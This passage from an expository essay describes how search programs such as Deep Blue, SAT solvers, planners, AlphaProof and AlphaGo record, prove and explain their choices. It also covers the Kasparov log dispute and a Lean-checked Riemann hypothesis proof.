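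ID3 could also solve the problem without the expert's subproblems, but it needed 175 examples instead of 61. The resulting trees were about 15% more efficient to run but much harder to understand. When Shapiro gave ID3 the 61 examples without the subproblems, its trees were right for only 72% of positions on average, compared with 62% for always answering "White wins". The rules were therefore compact and readable mostly because people supplied concepts they already had for the problem.

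The evidence that people could follow the rules is weaker than the evidence that the rules were correct. Kopec had helped to refine the program, and Shapiro did not test whether other players could apply the rules in their heads. A test with a readable name could also contain obscure code. In an earlier experiment on a simpler ending, Shapiro and his colleagues had often altered the tests to fix single errors, and the code became hard to understand. In two positions where White was already checkmated, the program correctly answered that White could not win, but gave other reasons. The commentary accurately reported the program's reasoning, though a chess player would have mentioned the checkmate.

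Michie describes systems built in a similar way for practical use. One forecast thunderstorms using thirty small sets of rules and compared well with the national forecasting centre in several tests. Another diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers and agreed with its human expert in all 30 test cases. But experts could divide these problems, like Shapiro's endgame, into manageable parts. By the 1990s, the strongest chess programs relied on much larger searches instead.

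### What Deep Blue could record

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, describes a search in three layers. One computer searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to 29 others, which searched a little further. Those computers passed the positions they reached to 480 custom chess chips, which usually searched another four or five moves and then captures and other forcing moves.

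Each chip ran a minimal-window search, so it could report only whether a position was better or worse than a threshold. This kept the circuits simple, but when the program needed an exact score, the computer controlling the chip had to repeat the search with different thresholds. If the score could be any of 64 values, for instance, the computer could halve the range each time and find the exact score in six searches.

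The chips kept no table of the positions they had searched. The designers had included a connection for an external table but ran out of time to use it. The computers controlling the chips did keep a table of results from the upper part of the search.

A fuller record would have been very large. In its longer searches against Kasparov, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or nearly 23 billion in three minutes. Storing these at ten bytes each would have taken about 227 gigabytes, but the disks in its thirty computers held 120 gigabytes in total. Reading the record at one position a second would have taken more than 700 years.

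The score for each position was also hard to interpret. The chips could recognise about 8,000 features, such as a badly protected king or a rook on an open line, and added up their values. When a quick estimate was good enough, the chips skipped the slower part of the calculation. A report that a position had fallen below the threshold did not list the features responsible.

Running Deep Blue's search again would not necessarily have reproduced the original, because small differences in timing could change which processor did which job, and so change the search. Campbell and colleagues say that this made faults much harder to find, but was not a major concern. That was reasonable for a machine built to win chess games, but reproducibility became more important when Kasparov questioned where a move had come from.

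### The second game

Deep Blue played White in the second game, on 4 May. On move 36 it exchanged pawns on the square b5 (36.axb5 in chess notation), which opened a line for its rooks. On move 37 it moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4), which left Kasparov with almost no chance of a counterattack. Many observers had expected it to move its queen to b6, which would have won pawns. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, writing from Kasparov's side in *A new era*, say the greedier queen move seemed more typical of a computer. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move.

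Kasparov's team then learned that he could have drawn by giving check repeatedly, and told him at lunch the next day. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that after the third game Kasparov told the audience that only the world's top players could have found 37.Be4. He could not understand how the same machine had then missed an easy draw, and suggested that people might have been making its moves. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, was furious.

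Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich had other grounds for suspicion. Deep Blue had played like an ordinary computer in the first game and like a strong grandmaster in the second. It had also spent fifteen minutes on one move after taking three or four on each of the others. They admit that they had no solid evidence, and that IBM's team might have adjusted the program between games or concealed its abilities in the first.

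The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was ordinary. Deep Blue's search at first rated the queen move best, but as the search went deeper, the move's score fell below the program's expected range because Kasparov would get good play in return for the pawns. The program then searched several alternatives and chose the bishop move, which kept its advantage without giving him those chances.

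The designers' paper supports this explanation of the long pause. Deep Blue normally stopped at a time limit, but it kept searching if the score of its preferred move had dropped by 15 points or more on its own scale, or seemed about to fall below the expected range. It could then use up to about a third of its remaining time. It often passed the normal limit for these reasons, though it reached the upper limit only once in the match. A long pause therefore suggests that the program had found a problem with its first choice, and is only weak evidence of human help.

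The two accounts disagree about when Deep Blue paused for about fifteen minutes. Schaeffer and Plaat say it was on 37.Be4, while Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say it was before move 35, when Deep Blue captured a knight. Both accounts come from people who followed the match closely, so memory and notes were not enough to settle even a simple question of timing.

Kasparov asked IBM for Deep Blue's logs. IBM refused during the match but later published them on the internet. Other chess programmers took a close interest in the disputed moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists an October 1997 forum discussion of move 36 and a June 2003 one about the second game's log.

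### What the logs could settle

For each successive search depth, the logs give the move Deep Blue ranked highest, with its score and the predicted line of play. A reader can use them to check whether Deep Blue initially ranked the queen move highest, when it switched to another move, and what score it gave that move. The recorded times can also show which move took fifteen minutes.

The missed draw is a harder case. Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation is that Deep Blue could search deep enough to find the bishop move's advantages, but not quite deep enough to find the draw. If the log shows a clear advantage for White at move 45, that is good evidence that the program had not found the draw. But the log can't show how close the program came to finding it, because Deep Blue didn't measure the full depth of its search.

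Campbell and colleagues later used Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single computer, to examine the position before move 37. They could record how far the software had searched, but had to simulate the chips to estimate how much further they had gone.

| Search stage | Shortest line in software (moves) | Longest line in software (moves) | Estimated longest line including the chips (moves) |
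|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 11–21 |
| 8 | 4 | 11 | 17–27 |
| 10 | 6 | 17 | 23–33 |
| 12 | 8 | 23 | 29–39 |

The estimates assume that the chips added between 6 and 16 moves, which leaves a ten-move range at every stage. "A few moves too deep" is a plausible explanation for the missed draw, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

The logs also leave out most of the reasons for the scores. The designers mention one feature that they consider critical to this game. A chess program usually gives a rook little credit for a line that its own pawn blocks, but Deep Blue gave it about half the value of an open line if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. This fits the game, in which Deep Blue lined up its rooks behind a pawn that could capture on b5, waited, and made the capture on move 36. The explanation would help a player understand moves that had looked human. However, it comes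 from the designers, and a list of moves and scores could not have shown how much the feature contributed.

The published logs also could not prove that nobody had intervened. IBM controlled both the machine and the files, so anyone who believed that people had chosen the moves could also believe that somebody had edited the record. Guarding against such edits requires a safeguard outside the log, for example a neutral observer who takes a copy during the game. Kasparov offered no proof that IBM had cheated, and the behaviour that made him suspicious has an ordinary explanation.

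Rerunning Deep Blue could not have settled the dispute. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, and even if it had been run again, a different move might have been due only to processor timing. If a newer chess program chooses 37.Be4, that shows a computer can find the move, which answers Kasparov's claim that only a top player could, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue found it.

### Asking for more than one move

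A modern chess engine normally reports a score, a search depth and its best line, which is the series of best moves it has found for both sides. For most other moves, the search establishes only that they are no better. Users can request exact scores for several moves, but this takes more computation.

By the alpha-beta formula, a four-move chess search must examine at least 2,449 positions to choose a move. Scoring a move exactly takes 1,259 positions and rejecting one takes 35, so each additional exact score adds 1,224. Scoring the best three moves exactly therefore doubles the size of the search, and scoring the best five triples it.

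The amount of extra work depends on the search depth. In a search five moves deep, rejecting a move already takes about half as much work as scoring it, so each additional exact score adds only about 3% to the total. Real engines extend some lines and cut others short, so the formula doesn't fit them exactly. But when the time for each move is fixed, scoring alternatives leaves less time to search deeper.

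Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster who may consult a strong program during a game. If the grandmaster is about to blunder, the program can show the opponent's best reply, which may make the mistake obvious at once. But they doubt that displaying a move the program rates higher would be enough to persuade a grandmaster who already has a reasonable one. Exact scores would show the size of the difference, but the grandmaster would still have to work out the reason for it.

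## Solvers that must prove that what they cut held no solution

A chess program that wrongly rejects a good move may still win, but when a program reports that a problem has no solution, one wrongly rejected branch can make the answer false. Suppose a chip maker wants to know whether any input would make a new circuit behave differently from the old one. If the program finds such an input, an engineer can feed it to both circuits and see the difference. If the program reports that there is none, the engineer has nothing to test. The answer depends entirely on the branches the program discarded, and a program that skipped some of them because of a bug would give the same answer.

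Many solvers therefore write out a proof as they search, and a separate, simpler program checks it. Unlike with Deep Blue's logs, it doesn't matter who ran the solver or who has handled the file since, because an altered proof either still establishes the result or fails the check.

### Guess, propagate, learn, delete

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its conditions to hold. The clause (a or not b), for example, requires a to be true or b to be false. The solver looks for values that satisfy every clause at once. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) point out in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that people solve many practical problems by translating them into this form, especially when they check hardware designs.

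The solver guesses a value for one variable. It then looks for clauses in which every condition but one has failed, since the remaining condition must hold. This step, called unit propagation, often fixes the values of more variables, and the solver repeats it until it has to guess again or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it works out which combination of values caused the problem and adds a clause that forbids that combination. These learned clauses serve the same purpose as the nogoods in a truth maintenance system.

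A long search can produce millions of learned clauses, and the solver has to keep checking them as it propagates. To stay fast, it periodically deletes most of them and keeps the ones it estimates will be useful. At worst, it has to learn a deleted clause again. But by the end of the search, most of the reasons for cutting branches are no longer in the solver's memory.

Proof logging preserves those reasons. As the solver runs, it records in a file each clause it learns or deletes. The file is usually in DRAT format, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology".

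### Checking a proof line by line

Four clauses are enough to show how this works:

1. (a or b)
2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or b)
4. (not a or not b)

Suppose the solver guesses that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. The only guess was that a is false, so the solver learns the one-condition clause "a". Now a must be true, clause 3 requires b to be true, and clause 4 requires it to be false. The solver has no guess left to undo, so the problem has no solution.

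The proof has two lines. The first is the clause "a", and the second is the empty clause, which can never hold because it has no condition that could be met. To check a line, the checker assumes that its clause is false and propagates. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from those the checker already has.

| Line of the proof | The checker assumes | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
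| a | a is false | b is true (clause 1) and false (clause 2) | accepts "a" |
| empty clause | nothing | a is true (first line), so b is true (clause 3) and false (clause 4) | accepts the proof |

The checker makes no guesses, so it doesn't need the solver's estimates or its reasons for starting with a. If clause 2 were missing and a faulty solver still wrote "a", the checker would assume that a is false, derive that b is true, and find no contradiction. It would therefore reject the line. The rejection would be correct, because setting a to false and b to true would then be a solution.

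Once the solver has learned "a", clauses 1 and 2 can no longer fail, so it may delete them and record the deletion. The checker can then delete them without any test, because removing a requirement never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Deleting them saves the checker time on later lines.

### Two hundred terabytes of cases

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The American mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The best earlier result was a colouring of the numbers up to 7,664. Heule, Kullmann and Marek found one that works up to 7,824. A computer can check their colouring in a second, but they needed a proof to show that no colouring works up to 7,825.

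They gave each number a variable and each triple two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue, so the 9,472 triples produced 18,944 clauses. They then simplified the problem, for example by removing any triple with a number that appears in no other triple, because that number can take whichever colour is needed at the end. They also added a clause fixing the colour of 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples. This clause doesn't follow from the others, but swapping red and blue in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so fixing one number's colour can't remove every solution. DRAT allows such steps, using a slightly longer test than the one above.

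Next, a program split the problem into a million subproblems, each fixing the colours of at least a dozen numbers, and split those again into billions of smaller ones. At each split it chose the number whose colour seemed likely to restrict the others most. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the program's standard settings. They adjusted the settings by hand and finished in 35,000, or about two days on 800 processors. A reader of the proof can see where the program split the problem, but not the estimates behind the splits.

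The proof had to establish that the simplifications were valid, that each of the million subproblems had no solution, and that together they covered every case. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression, which was still too much to share. The published 68-gigabyte certificate contains only the splits. Anyone who wants the full proof can rerun the solver in about 13,000 processor hours, then check the result in another 16,000.

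A bug in the checker could still make it accept a false proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes verifying the theorem again with a checker that had itself been proved correct. This checker needed a more detailed proof, and the conversion enlarged the file from 175 to 389 terabytes. Solving took 508 processor days, converting 871 and checking 2,608, so conversion and checking together took almost seven times as much processor time as the search. Even then, the result depends on the clauses being a correct translation of Graham's question. The original translation program is 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

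Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but they did find a short explanation of the last step. With the colour of 2,520 fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are both, say, red, and 625 and 7,800 are both blue. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both pairs of squares add up to 61,230,625, but the reader has to go back to the search to learn why those four numbers must have those colours.

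Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists or whether an enormous list of cases is the best possible proof. If the list is the best possible, the solver's records aren't missing an explanation, because no shorter one exists.

### Proofs about costs and plans

Many practical problems require finding the cheapest solution. To prove that a delivery schedule costing 100 is the cheapest, a solver must show that no schedule costs 99 or less, which is again a claim about the branches it discarded. VeriPB, a proof checker for such problems, uses inequalities between variables that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a driver has three possible jobs, a, b and c, and any two of them clash, so a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3. Dividing by two gives a + b + c ≤ 1½, and since the total must be a whole number, the driver can do at most one job. VeriPB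 can check each of these steps by simple arithmetic.

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) measured how long it takes to write and check proofs for a solver that passes parts of an optimisation problem to other programs. Writing the proof added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but at least doubled it for a tenth of the problems. The solver finished 741 problems with proof logging and 746 without. Checking took a median of 5.9 times the solving time, and the proof checker VeriPB confirmed 712 of the proofs within its ten-hour limit.

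The proofs also exposed wrong answers. Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimiser, wrongly reported finding the best solution nine times, on four of the problems. A version of the optimiser SCIP designed to avoid rounding errors did so four times. The false reports looked just like the correct ones, and the researchers found them only because they had asked for proofs.

Here too, researchers have built checkers that are themselves proved correct, such as CakePB. *PBLean* (2026) describes a way to bring VeriPB's proofs into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. PBLean produces a theorem that mathematicians can use in larger proofs, whereas CakePB returns only a verdict. On one problem about a network of 101 points, PBLean took about 200 seconds and CakePB took less than one.

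With a trusted proof checker, people can use solvers whose code nobody has examined. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes instructions for building specialised SAT solvers. Under these instructions, an "unsatisfiable" answer counts only after VeriPB accepts the proof and CakePB accepts an expanded version of it.

Planning programs, which look for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, need a different sort of certificate when no plan exists. In 2017 Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert proposed that the planner describe a set of states with three properties: it contains the starting state, it contains no goal state, and no action leads out of it. If all three hold, no plan can reach the goal.

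The Fifteen Puzzle is a famous example. If someone lifts out the 14 and 15 of a solved puzzle and puts them back the wrong way round, no series of slides can correct them. If the frame is coloured like a chessboard, each slide exchanges the gap with one tile and moves the gap to a square of the other colour, so the gap can return to its original square only after an even number of exchanges. Swapping two tiles takes an odd number. All of the roughly ten trillion arrangements that can be reached from the faulty start obey this rule, and the solved puzzle breaks it. A checker doesn't have to list these arrangements, only confirm the three properties. A person can also see from this certificate why the puzzle can't be solved. A planner may instead describe its set of states with a long formula that a program can check just as well but few people could follow.

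*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to costs, so that a planner can prove that no plan has a lower cost than the one it found. The verifier confirms that a set of inequalities correctly describes the planning problem. It then copies the certificate's variables to represent the state after an action, and checks the planner's proofs of the three properties. A modified A* can produce such certificates with modest extra work. The certificates preserve the evidence that a route is shortest, which frontier search deletes.

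### AlphaProof and the unlimited choice of moves

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe it as inspired by AlphaZero, an earlier program that taught itself to play chess and Go. In AlphaProof's search, the states are unfinished proofs and the moves are tactics, instructions such as "use induction" or "simplify both sides". Lean carries out each tactic and returns what remains to be proved, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply.

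Suppose the program has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. If it uses induction, Lean returns two goals: to show that the statement holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. The first is trivial. The second takes some algebra, because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The proof needs both goals, so an easy one doesn't make up for an impossible one. Rigby (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper*, explains that AlphaProof therefore scores such a move by the harder of its goals.

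Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the possible tactics at each step of a proof are unlimited. AlphaProof uses a language model to propose a few at each step and, as Hubert and colleagues describe, samples more at points that become important to the search. Because it never generates the rest, a statement may still be true and have a short proof even if every tactic AlphaProof tries fails. Its failure therefore proves nothing about the statement, unlike a SAT solver's failure on every branch, which proves that the formula has no solution.

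The triples proof had to include a million dead ends because it established that no solution exists by ruling out every branch. When AlphaProof succeeds, its proof needs only the steps that worked. For example, a Lean proof about odd numbers would contain the induction and the algebra, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the program had first spent an hour on other approaches.

According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a separate geometry program, one point short of a gold medal. Two years later, AI systems were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

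### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

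The day after, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes further checks, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded on a public page. All 175,187 code modules compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Someone also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file of more than 61 billion bytes.

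Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people must check that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The triples proof had the same weak point in its 19-line translation program. For the Riemann proof, the Lean organisations confirmed the wording of the statement as well as the logic, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

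The checks covered only the code. Alpöge had also written that Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several news outlets repeated the figure. Three days later he said the figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have checked it, because he hadn't released the explanation.

### Correct, but not yet understood

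Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in those circumstances. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the decision and wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

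Anyone can trace a theorem in Lean back to the results it depends on, much as users of a truth maintenance system could follow its justifications. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers who traced the proof this way found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of it. The rest was supporting material, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. However, only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments, so readers had to work out what each part was for.

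Formal proofs usually run longer than human ones because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). But much of the length in this case was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. They had expanded the definitions into one long chain of steps, simplified it, and divided it up again. Lean could check each change, so they could simplify boldly without risking an invalid proof.

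Sernau's versions prove the same theorems, but they are not a record of how Claude and Alpöge proved them, and some parts use completely different arguments. A mathematician who studies the short version will learn why the hypothesis is true but may learn little about how the original search arrived at it. This hardly matters to most mathematicians, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether Claude found new ideas or combined old ones, since a later rewrite could have added or removed ideas.

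Understanding has come quickly since then. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes one of its central ideas as a conflict between how divisible certain mathematical objects are and how large they can be. In a much simpler case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 that lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. Two other projects, which relied heavily on AI, have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but as of about 1 December nobody had independently reviewed either account in full.

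Lean also doesn't check the readable account of a proof. When Anthropic published a proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about which calculations have efficient shortcuts, it released a 70-page paper along with the Lean code. Anthropic states in its notes that no human mathematician had checked the proof, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, and that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything the paper claims. The theorem is proved, but the Lean check won't reveal whether the paper explains a step badly or wrongly.

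Terence Tao of UCLA was less hopeful about the Riemann proof. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and comparing the method to strip-mining. Rubinstein's 15 steps weaken the first criticism, but the second is harder to answer. Mathematicians who work on a problem for decades also learn which approaches fail and why, and they often develop new theories to get around the obstacles. A Lean file contains none of this. Some of the surplus code may be left over from approaches that Claude tried and dropped, but without comments, nobody can distinguish it from code that is just clumsy.

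Alpöge's note includes some history of the work. In the passages Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that he steered the work towards a simplified version of the problem, where he already had two promising ideas to combine. Claude then took over and at one point suggested how long a crucial chain of transformations should be. Alpöge describes that suggestion and mentions tens of others like it.

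Companies can also leave out whole problems that their systems failed to solve. In *Two critical updates re* (August 2026), Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had announced the open problems its model solved but not the ones it tried and failed to solve, which he called "a numerator without a denominator". He was concerned with how good the model really was, but mathematicians could also use a list of the failures to decide where a new idea is most needed. A failed search would show only that one system hadn't found a proof.

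## Planners and game programs that answer "why not that move?"

Most planning programs can't prove that their plan is the best. They stop at a plan that works, or at the best they have found when time runs out, and they often keep little record of the alternatives. A dispatcher who expected a different plan will still want to know why the program didn't choose it. One way to find out is to rerun the planner and require it to include the dispatcher's suggestion.

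### Forcing the alternative

People who ask a planner "why did you do A?" often have in mind an action B that they would have taken themselves. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) proposes that the program follow its plan up to that point, take action B, plan again from there, and compare the two plans. The planner's actual reason for choosing A is often uninformative. Many planners pick the action that most reduces an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, so an accurate answer would be "because it got me closer to the goal". Giving the estimates for A and B is little better, because they mean nothing to someone who doesn't know how the planner works.

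Suppose a depot has a van and a cargo bike, and must deliver one parcel to a school and another to a clinic in as little working time as possible. Loading a parcel onto a vehicle, or unloading it at the depot, takes one minute. The van takes 10 minutes to reach the school and 10 more to reach the clinic, while the bike takes 25 minutes to get to the clinic. The planner puts both parcels on the van, and the dispatcher asks why it didn't put the clinic's parcel on the bike.

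| Plan | Loading and unloading (minutes) | Travel (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: both parcels go by van | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Clinic's parcel goes on the bike, comes off again, and both go by van | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Clinic's parcel goes on the bike, and the bike must deliver it | 2 | 35 | 37 |

The 24-minute plan follows the dispatcher's instruction but defeats its purpose. Fox and colleagues foresaw that a planner might undo the user's action. They considered forbidding the planner to return to the situation where the user stepped in, but it could still rejoin its original plan a few steps later. The 37-minute plan is more useful because it shows that delivering by bike would add 15 minutes.

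The answer also depends on what the planner was set to minimise. If the dispatcher cares more about fuel than working time, the bike may be the better choice, because it halves the van's driving. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring both plans by the user's measure as well, so the program can show when the disagreement is about priorities.

In the researchers' example, two rovers had to collect samples and take a picture. The original plan took 53 units of time and used Rover 0 to collect a rock sample. When the researchers barred Rover 0 from collecting that sample, the new plan took 63 units and left all the work to Rover 1. They then asked why Rover 1 did everything. When they required the planner to use Rover 0 for something, it sent Rover 0 on a pointless drive. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan.

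The explanation was in the problem description. Rover 0 could not reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carried a camera that could take the picture, so the rock sample was the only useful job Rover 0 could do. The repeated searches pointed towards this, but a person had to work it out.

### What people ask and how long the answers take

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposed answering "why not" questions with a wrapper around an existing planner, so that users get their answers from a program they already rely on. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues built such a wrapper in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). Their system rewrites the planning problem so that every valid plan must respect the user's suggestion, then gives the rewritten problem to the unmodified planner.

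To learn what people want to know about plans, researchers showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all the questions called for a comparison with another plan. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action. Another 35 were about why the planner had used one action instead of another.

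People who ask why something was done often don't say what alternative they have in mind. Krarup and colleagues repeat the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Users of Krarup and colleagues' system avoid this confusion by choosing a type of question from a menu and filling in the actions they mean.

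The researchers then randomly generated 840 questions about problems from planning competitions. For each problem, the median time to find a plan that met the question's constraint was less than four seconds longer than the original planning time. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. A user who gets no plan can't tell whether the suggestion is impossible or just difficult, unless the planner can also produce a certificate that no plan exists. On 20 of 30 problems, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes after twelve questions had each added a constraint.

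In a final study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand a plan for moving pallets around a warehouse. Ten saw each new plan beside the original, with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the two plans without highlighting. The first group asked an average of 5.1 questions and gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 questions and a median rating of 3 in the second group. This suggests that people benefit from help with the comparison as well as from the extra plan. However, the ratings only measure satisfaction, and the researchers did not track how the volunteers' understanding changed.

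### A comparison the planner never made

The dispatcher can rely on the figure of 15 minutes, but it may not have influenced the planner's choice. The planner might have tried the van first because a programmer listed it first, found a workable plan and stopped. Or it might have rejected the bike because of a poor estimate. The second search would give the same answer in either case. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method works with any planner because it doesn't use the planner's internal workings, so it can't answer questions about the planning process.

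On the harder problems in their experiments, many of the forced plans were better than the originals, even though the questions were random. In the most extreme case, replacing one action shortened a plan from about 256 units of time to 171. If a user had asked why the planner didn't use that action, the answer "because it would take longer" would have been false. The original search had missed a better plan, perhaps because a misleading estimate had led it to a more complicated one.

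A user who only wants a good plan has gained from asking, and Krarup and colleagues present the process as a negotiation in which the user can improve the plan. Clancey's version of MYCIN let doctors propose treatments for a similar comparison. But an engineer who wants to fix the planner needs to know where the first search went wrong, and the second search doesn't show that.

### Monte Carlo tree search

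Some programs keep better records of the original search. Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game programs, stores the number of times it has tried each move and the average result. It builds its tree through repeated trials, each with four steps:

- **Selection.** The program starts at the current position and follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position with a move it hasn't tried.
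- **Expansion.** It adds the position after that move to the tree.
- **Simulation.** It plays on from there to the end of the game, often with random moves, and notes who won.
- **Backing-up.** It adds the result to the totals for every move on the path it followed.

In the standard version, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of trials the move has had, w is how many of them were wins, and N is the number of trials for all the moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have done well, while the second favours moves with few trials. The constant c sets the balance between them. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most trials.

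Suppose a program with c = 0.5 has run 100 trials on a position with three moves.

| Move | Trials | Wins | Average | Bonus for few trials | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 24 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The program tries C next because C has had so few trials. If C loses, its selection score falls to 0.69 and the program returns to A.

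This program keeps returning to C, which beam search would have dropped for good, and can always report an average for it. But that average comes from only six trials. If one of C's losses had been a win, its average would be 0.50 instead of 0.33, while the same change would raise A's only from 0.60 to 0.61. Even a move that wins 60% of the time has about an 18% chance of winning two or fewer of six independent trials. The average also sets no limit on C's true value, unlike the bounds that an alpha-beta program proves.

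The program could give a better answer about the rejected moves by testing each of them as often as it tested A. This would take another 110 trials, more than doubling the search. An efficient program skips these trials because the moves look unpromising.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, counting both players' moves, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row, near the edge of the board. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators first assumed the move was a mistake.

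AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that a policy network narrowed down the moves to consider and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. The policy network had learned from games between human experts, and it gave each move a probability p. In AlphaGo's selection formula, the bonus for few trials was

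c × p × √N / (1 + n)

so moves that a human expert would probably play got more attention. With the same number of trials, a move with a probability of one in five gets a bonus 2,000 times as large as one with a probability of one in ten thousand.

After the game, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, reviewed the program's calculations and found that the policy network had given move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand. This number estimated how likely a human was to play the move, not whether it would win. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, an essay on the game, argues that the move must have had a very high average value to overcome such a low probability.

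The statistics therefore explain part of why AlphaGo chose the move. The policy network gave it a very low probability of being played by a human, and the commentators also thought it unlikely, but the move scored well enough in AlphaGo's look-ahead to outweigh this. The statistics don't explain what was good about the positions that followed, because the average value came from the value network and quick simulated games, and neither supplied reasons. The commentators might also have asked why AlphaGo didn't play the move they had expected. If AlphaGo had given that move only a few trials, its average value would not have been a reliable answer.

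Running AlphaGo again might not have settled such questions either. The essay notes that AlphaGo's search involved random sampling, so the same trained program might have chosen a different move the second time. Deep Blue might also have chosen differently when rerun, because of differences in timing.

### Looking for mistakes in the tree

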